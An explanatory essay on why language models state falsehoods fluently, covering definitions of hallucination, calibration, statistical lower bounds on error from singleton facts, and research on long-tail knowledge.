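# Why language models state falsehoods fluently: hallucination, calibration and the storage of knowledge

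## What hallucination and calibration mean

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, sometimes answer a question with a falsehood that reads just like a true answer. Researchers call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best openly available models, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

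A person has only one birthday, so at least two of those answers must have been wrong. The researchers also asked three other models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. One of the models, GPT-4o, gave the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but was off by one year on the date.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines it in nearly the same words. The definition excludes nonsense, such as a garbled string of words or a birthday on 31 February, which wouldn't fool anyone. Kalai and colleagues leave such output out of their main analysis because good models rarely produce it. The definition also excludes fiction written at a user's request, which isn't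 presented as fact.

Researchers disagree mostly about what "false" means, because one can check a statement against the world, a text the user supplied, or the model's training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a user who pastes in a document that says Google was founded in 2001. If the model answers 1998, it is correct but contradicts the document. The paper classes this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, the usual name for output that conflicts with the input. Under the definition above, it is not a hallucination, because the answer is true. An answer can also be false and conflict with the input, as when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

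*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. It treats being wrong about the world as a separate problem, which it calls factuality. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo, 2021" when someone asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* doesn't count it as a hallucination.

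A decent argument for Bang and colleagues' definition is that different errors need different remedies. An outdated model needs newer information, while a model that describes a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong (another of their examples) needs to decline to answer. But outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia, and otherwise to ask about things that don't exist anywhere. For most purposes the plain sense, false about the world, is easier to apply and closer to what users care about. The choice of definition matters less for the theory than one might expect because, as Kalai and colleagues note, if the training data contain only truths, a false statement has no support in them and is a hallucination on either definition.

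A liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive, whereas a model that gives three different dates in three tries looks much more like it is guessing. The nearest human comparison is probably confabulation, the psychiatric term for false memories that fill a gap. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that people who confabulate don't intend to deceive and typically believe what they are saying. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) propose that the field use "confabulation" instead of "hallucination", because a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus and a language model has no senses.

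*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in generating them. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D). The birthday answers fit this description well. The definition excludes common misconceptions that a model has absorbed from its training data, because the model will repeat them every time, and asking again won't expose them.

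The *Scientific American* opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Macbeth's eyes normally work and fail him only when he sees the dagger, but on this view a language model never had anything like eyes, and even its true statements are bullshit. This makes the term less useful for counting errors, because it covers true and false statements alike. The charge of indifference is also partly empirical, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which at least complicates the charge. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects all three metaphors as unhelpful, but "hallucination"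 has remained in use.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (DEEPSEEK might become D, EEP, SEE and K, which is one reason why counting its letters is hard for a model). At each position, the model uses the preceding text to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

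The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues write it for whole texts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text drawn from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the penalty for the text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens.

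Nothing in this formula refers to truth. According to OpenAI, the statements have no true/false labels, and the model sees only examples of fluent language. The loss does reward accurate probabilities. If "rain" follows a certain phrase in 30% of cases, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "rain" a probability of exactly 30%. Pretraining therefore steadily pushes the resulting model, called a base model, to match its probabilities to frequencies.

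The same procedure teaches grammar and style much more reliably than single facts. Nearly every page of text contains evidence about how verbs agree, how to close a bracket and what an encyclopedia entry sounds like, and what the model learns from one page carries over to the next. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, and while Einstein's appears again and again, someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary. OpenAI compares this to labelling photographs of pets. Given enough pictures, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but however good it is, it will never learn to tell an animal's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date.

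A model can learn that "was born on" calls for a date, and what a date looks like, without learning the date a particular person was born. It then puts nearly all its probability on dates but spreads it over many of them. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Someone who asks the same question three times may well get three different dates, all correctly formatted.

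A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that the base model had copied from its data. But it also changes the goal from matching the frequencies of text to earning a high score, and where "I don't know" gets no credit, guessing can earn a higher score.

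### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right, its confidence is calibrated. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, drawing on a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. Under a lax standard, the average forecast only has to match the share of days with rain. Dawid's strict standard requires a match at every level, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

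A forecaster can meet even the strict standard while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, announcing 30% every morning meets it but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore a separate ability, and a model can have it without being calibrated. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 70 answers that are all right and 95% to 30 answers that are all wrong. Sorting by confidence separates them perfectly, but the model is badly calibrated because none of the answers it gave 95% are right. Farquhar and colleagues measure this ability with AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty rating than a randomly picked right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

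Declining when unsure takes a further step, in which a person or system uses the probability to decide whether to answer. A model may correctly put 2% on its best guess and output the guess anyway. The user can't see that probability, and "15-06" looks the same whether the model gave it 2% or 99%. As Müller and colleagues observe, calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities and does not by itself show the reader how confident the model is. A user can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but the answer is also generated text and may differ from the internal probability, so it needs a separate calibration check.

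"Calibrated" has two different meanings in discussions of hallucination, and confusing them muddles the argument. One concerns a model's probabilities. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities tracked its accuracy closely, but they tracked it less well after reinforcement learning. Calibration is easier to check on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one letter with one probability. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of either string can be far below the probability of the claim it expresses.

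The other use of "calibration" describes how a model behaves when told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target, say 75%. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, whatever the target, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right exceeds the target and declines the rest. A tester can check this without access to the model's internal probabilities by varying the target and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models are behaviorally calibrated.

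A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when almost all its answers are hallucinations. Suppose we ask a base model for the birthdays of 365 people who never appear in its training data. It gives every date the same probability, about 0.27%, and outputs one date for each person. About one of the 365 answers will be right, which matches the 0.27%, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The other 364 or so are hallucinations. A model with calibrated behaviour would have declined every question, because 0.27% is below any sensible confidence target.

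A model's behaviour can be badly calibrated even when its probabilities are well calibrated, so two claims that seem to conflict can both be correct. Like many others, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, treat hallucination as a failure of calibration in behaviour, because models answer confidently where they should hold back. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of base models that applies precisely when their probabilities are calibrated. They also point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build from a database of fixed questions, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system's probabilities would be a very poor model of ordinary text.

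### Three measures and 100 questions

Most measurements of hallucination look only at behaviour. The tester puts a set of questions, and counts how many the model gets right, gets wrong or declines. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. The hallucination rate, in the definition that Jackson and colleagues use, takes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly and asks what share of those it answered wrongly. (They also have a category for partly right answers, which count as not correct but not as wrong.) A third measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, per 100 questions. Two invented models show how these behave:

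| On 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 40 | 6 |
| Declined | 10 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | 34 |

Model A is ahead on accuracy, and model B is far ahead on the other two. Which is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, A scores $50 - 40k$ and B scores $40 - 6k$, so B overtakes A once $k$ exceeds 10/34, or about 0.3. Ranking by accuracy sets $k$ to zero. Anyone who thinks a false answer does at least a third as much harm as a true answer does good should prefer B.

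Real models differ in the same way. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and declined 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is two points more accurate. OpenAI treats the share of all questions answered wrongly, 75% against 26%, as the hallucination rate. Dividing instead by the number of questions not answered correctly gives 99% and 33%, so rates from different publishers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

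A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a hallucination rate of 100%, and a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how many falsehoods a user will meet. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in scoring models by right minus wrong, since a model that always declined would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 they tested in 2025. Even the most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions.

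Scores have risen considerably since then, but which model ranks first still depends on the measure. In the December 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads both on accuracy, with 79%, and on right minus wrong, with 67. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, out of 21 that it did not get right, so its hallucination rate must be above one half. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third with 8%. An example from OpenAI helps explain how a small model can do well on this measure. Given a question in Māori, a small model with no Māori can simply decline, whereas a model with a little Māori has the harder task of judging whether it has enough to answer.

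## Why learning from text produces some falsehoods

A base model would produce falsehoods about some subjects even if every sentence in its training data were true. The argument for this is statistical and begins with an old problem about counting species.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a naturalist traps 1,000 butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species missing from the catch. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of species that appear exactly once, divided by the number of butterflies caught. If 50 species appear once, the chance is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

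This works because the next butterfly is in nearly the same position as each of the 1,000 already caught. If we set aside one of those and check whether its species is among the other 999, the species is missing only if that butterfly is the sole one of its kind. This is true of 50 of the 1,000, so the next butterfly has about a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. The total probability of everything that a sample doesn't contain is called the missing mass. In large samples, this way of estimating it is very accurate, whatever the distribution. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz (2003) in their proofs, which implies that an estimate from 10 million observations is within 0.2 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time.

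The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in a language model's training data, divided by the number of training examples. It estimates what fraction of new text will state facts the model has never seen.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't seen the post can't tell it from thousands of similar sentences with a different lunch or day. By contrast, anyone who has learned how numbers work can see that 572 is less than 120,523, even if they have never seen the two compared.

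Their setting is idealised. All the training text is true, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that false claims of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones, and that every claim absent from the training data is equally likely to be true.

Some share of ordinary text states facts that aren't in the training data, and the singleton rate estimates that share. A calibrated model has to give unseen claims, taken together, about as much probability as they really have. But it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and because the false ones are so much more numerous, nearly all of that probability lands on them. The model therefore hallucinates at about the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%:

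$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, Mis is the model's miscalibration, $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false claims, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose the singleton rate for posts about lunch is 50%, there are a million false claims for every true one, and the model has trained on 10 million posts. The last two terms then add up to only a quarter of a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 49.7% of the posts it wrote about lunch.

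Kalai and Vempala define calibration over whole claims. They group claims by the probability that the model gives them, and compare that probability with how often the claims in each group occur in real text. Calibration on single words wouldn't be enough for their argument. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word, but hallucination was never much of a problem with them because they mostly produce gibberish.

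The errors in this result come from facts the model never saw. The singletons, which are facts it saw once, are only used to estimate how many unseen facts there are. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises all its training data, including the singletons, and makes up unseen claims at the singleton rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate, so no proof could establish a much higher lower bound for calibrated models in general.

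The theorem doesn't explain some of the best-known hallucinations, such as the references to books and articles that models have often made up. Real references rarely appear only once in training data, because authors list them on their CVs and several indexes repeat them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that hallucinating references is not statistically inevitable, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The facts that do appear only once, even in data that cover much of the web, are in their view unremarkable ones in places like public meeting notes. Developers raise the proportion of such facts by removing duplicates.

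### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues generalize this result by comparing two tasks, writing a text and judging whether a given text is valid. Judging seems easier, since writing implicitly requires rejecting every bad text, while judging requires considering only one. They prove a version of this, showing that a base model that would make a poor judge must also make errors when it writes.

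They call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The base model becomes a judge through a simple rule. If it gives a text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Nobody needs to build this judge, which exists only for the proof. The result is

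$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
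- $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. Some share of real text gets a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ from the model, and so does some share of the model's own output. $\delta$ is the difference between these two shares.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each of these errors makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. So the model writes such errors at least twice as often as the judge mislabels them on the test.

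Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts classified as errors. Half of the test items are real text, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of real text below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, the same share of its own output lies below the threshold, give or take $\delta$. Little of this output can be valid, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the results for text above and below the threshold gives the formula.

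The lower bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose the only texts are statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, none of whom appears in the training data. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, and a model with no information gives each the same probability, 1/365,000. This is below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge classifies every statement as an error. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid statements, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

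Spelling is at the other extreme. A model that has read enough text can recognise nearly every misspelling, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to zero and the formula doesn't force any errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, makes the same distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. The formula is of no use for true-or-false questions, where there are as many valid answers as errors and the second term alone is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

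### Why training keeps δ small

The bound would be harmless if $\delta$ were large, so the argument needs a reason to think that it isn't. Kalai and colleagues find one in the cross-entropy loss. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of texts above the threshold, and suppose that these make up 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output, so that $\delta$ is 0.1. Now multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{A}$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to one. The loss changes with $s$ at the rate

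$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$$

In the example this is −0.1, so increasing $s$ slightly would lower the loss. The loss would stop falling only when the two shares match, at an $s$ of about 1.56. In general, whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, a crude one-parameter adjustment would improve the model's predictions of text. A large network should easily approximate that adjustment, and training favors such improvements, so $\delta$ should end up small.

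I think of this as a strong argument for a fairly weak property.

The calibration condition concerns a single probability threshold, and even a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it. The GPT-4 charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint support the condition only indirectly, because they show calibration on the letters of multiple-choice answers. A developer could measure $\delta$ by taking a batch of training texts and a batch of the model's own texts, and comparing the fraction of each to which the model gives a probability above the threshold.

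### The bound for birthdays

Real models answer prompts, so Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text sometimes gives this answer and sometimes an "I don't know", which also counts as valid. The singleton rate is now the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

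$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in sampling the training data.

Suppose a model trains on 10 million statements of birthdays, 2 million people appear exactly once, and $\delta$ is zero. The singleton rate is 20%. There are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 10 million is about 16.1, so the third term is 131.7/3,162, or 4.2 points. The model must therefore answer at least 15.3% of birthday questions incorrectly.

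The same theorem includes an upper bound. Some calibrated algorithm achieves

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{M + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $M$ is the largest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this comes to about 20.4%. The best calibrated model thus has an error rate of between 15.3% and 20.4%. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the range would narrow to between 18.9% and 20.0%. With only 100,000, the allowance for chance would exceed 20 points and the lower bound would be worthless.

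The proof treats a birthday that isn't in the training data as if it were chosen after training, since the trained model can't depend on it. The judge is then right half the time on average, whatever verdicts it would give on the possible dates. The missing mass therefore puts a lower bound on the judge's error rate, and the reduction turns this into a lower bound on the model's error rate.

Each question counts toward the percentages in proportion to how often it comes up, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than an obscure person's. The error rate would be much higher for people picked at random from a population register, because little or nothing has been written about most of them.

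### Why a calibrated model doesn't simply decline

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about people who don't appear in its training data, which counts as a valid response in the theorem. But a calibrated base model declines to answer only as often as its training text leaves such questions unanswered. Suppose 2% of the texts that raise the question of someone's birthday leave it unanswered. For a person who doesn't appear in the training data, the algorithm behind the upper bound then declines 2% of the time and gives a random date the other 98%.

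People who write about a birthday usually know it or have looked it up, so the text reflects what they knew and gives no sign of what a future model will not know. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with an admission of having no idea, because the training data contain few such sentences. The model can therefore correctly predict that a date comes next, correctly favour no particular date, and still state without qualification a date that is almost certainly wrong.

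### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling the singleton rate. They drew training data from Pareto distributions, in which a few items are very common and many are rare. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could make almost every fact appear once or almost every fact appear many times.

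The first experiments used n-gram models, a family that includes the trigram models above. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay well below 100% because its lower bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration rose too.

If miscalibration lowers the bound, adding some on purpose might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating some training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. For the n-gram models, repeating 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

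They then trained four small neural networks on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. In one test with T5-small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Hallucination in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after this change, whereas in an ordinary run it kept improving slowly.

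The 40% figure is probably a poor guide to current chatbots. The same late repetition increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, whose decoder-only design is much closer to today's assistants. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%, and repetition at both ends had no effect on any of the models. The biographies are also far more regular than ordinary text.

Repeating facts in training doesn't give a model any new ones. Miao and Kearns think it shifts probability from uncertain claims to a few that the model has learned well, so the model makes things up less often. The drawback is that the model may keep returning to the repeated facts. Miao and Kearns compare this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

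### Other causes of error

A model may also judge validity poorly because it is the wrong kind of model for the task, even when the information it needs is in the training data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and should end with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, in this case "out of", so it can't tell the sentences apart. If both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

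Kalai and colleagues put miscounted letters in the same category. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly got the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK wrong, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. If the two had similar training data, as they assume, the difference must lie in the models. A model receives the word in chunks rather than single letters, and writing out the letters gets around this.

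Unfamiliar prompts cause errors too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that certain models may get wrong whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier because the training data may contain few such questions. Some prompts have no true continuation. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins to name the 15 Elves of San Salami.

Other questions have definite answers that are too hard to compute. Suppose someone asks a model to decrypt a message in a secure cipher. Without the key, no efficient method can tell the true message from a random one, so a model that can't break the cipher can judge a proposed decryption no better than chance. By the reduction, if the model is calibrated and the text it learned from always supplies an answer, it will almost always give a wrong decryption. Kalai and colleagues include this case to show that even a far more capable system would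 have to decline or guess on some questions.

Real training data, unlike the data considered so far, contain falsehoods, and models copy these too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called them "imitative falsehoods". Their test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The larger models of the time generally did worse on it, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. This meant that getting better at predicting text could make a model less truthful.

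Post-training has since reduced these copied errors. They are probably easier to correct than a wrong birthday, because the web usually contains both a popular misconception and its correction, so developers only have to teach the model which one to give. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, the model has no correct answer to draw on. Copied errors remain a risk where few people have published a correction or where someone plants them deliberately. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found medical models vulnerable to this kind of data poisoning.

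### Whether hallucination occurs, and how often

The theorems apply to calibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to eliminate hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as its probability of producing a statement that isn't in its training data. All the training statements are true, so a model that only repeats them never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse very nearly holds. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of statements absent from the training data. If the innovation rate is above zero, then the hallucination rate is above zero with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, whether or not the model is calibrated.

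How often the model hallucinates depends on how much probability it gives to statements it did not see in training. Suppose only one in 10,000 of these unseen statements is true. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. If the model spreads this probability over many statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates it on a few, it has almost certainly picked false ones.

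Under the weaker of their two sets of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on hallucination that shrank as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Under the same assumptions, Das and Srivastava prove a bound that doesn't depend on the amount of data, so a model that still innovates after training on a huge corpus still hallucinates.

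This result assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it applies to arbitrary facts and doesn't rule out a model saying something both new and true. For example, a correct sum that nobody has written down before is an innovation, and a model that has learned arithmetic can produce any number of them without hallucinating. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

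Their experiments don't add much. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But they counted a generated text as a hallucination if a person or a language model didn't accept it as a review, which tests for gibberish more than for falsehood. One practical advantage of the innovation rate is that a developer with access to the training data can measure it directly.

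### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim that hallucination is inevitable, but they mean different things. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the theory of computation and counts any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function as a hallucination. Given a list of models, one can define a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, the second model's answer on the second question, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong somewhere.

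The theorem is mathematically sound, but it has little bearing on the hallucinations users encounter. Under this definition, "I don't know" is also a mismatch whenever the ground truth contains an answer, so a model gets no credit for declining to answer. The questions a model must fail on may also be ones nobody would ever ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that such errors are inevitable but argue that they can be made statistically negligible, and that the theorem therefore can't explain the problems models have in practice.

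Another line of work concerns a trade-off between breadth and validity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a learner that is given valid examples from an unknown language, gets no feedback on its mistakes, and has to produce new valid examples. Das and Srivastava recount that such a learner was long known to be unable, in general, to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid. But Kalai and colleagues summarise that paper and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The repeated biographies of Miao and Kearns look like a small practical case of this trade-off, since their models made fewer errors by keeping to a narrower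 range.

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title. Kalai and colleagues also reject that claim, pointing to a database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. This example refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but it is much weaker evidence that a useful general assistant can avoid it, because a neural network, unlike a database, has no list of what it contains. To decline at the right moments, a model needs to distinguish what it has learned from what merely sounds plausible, which is the judging task again.

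In the birthday example, such a model could remember every birthday in its training data and decline to answer about everyone else. It would answer about 80% of the questions correctly and decline the other 20%. Its $\delta$ would be about 0.2, above the minimum of 0.153 that the theorem requires of a model that makes no errors. It would say "I don't know" far more often than people do when they write about birthdays, so it would predict text less well, but that would matter little to someone who wanted to know a birthday.

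## Well-covered and niche subjects

The birthday theorem divides facts into those that are in the training data and those that aren't, but in practice some facts are covered much more than others. A famous poet's birthplace may appear in 10,000 web documents and a minor poet's in ten. Neither fact adds to the singleton rate, yet a model is much more likely to get the famous poet's birthplace right.

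Part of the reason is that models get less training on rare facts. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on the very many facts that each appear rarely in the training data, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that the expected adjustment to a model's weights for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. The famous birthplace therefore gets about a thousand times as much training as the obscure one, and later adjustments for unrelated text may overwrite the little that the model learned about the obscure one.

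### Counting documents

The classic measurement comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that support the answer to a given question, such as where Dante was born. They used software to identify the people, places and other entities mentioned in each document, because people can state the same fact in many ways and a search for an exact sentence would miss most of the relevant documents. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

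The count is crude because a page can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When the researchers read a random relevant document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. Simpler counts were worse at predicting accuracy. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them had no correlation with accuracy. A model can be trained on many documents about a person and still lack a particular fact about them.

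Kandpal and colleagues then tested two model families whose training data is public on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from ten to 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million weights.

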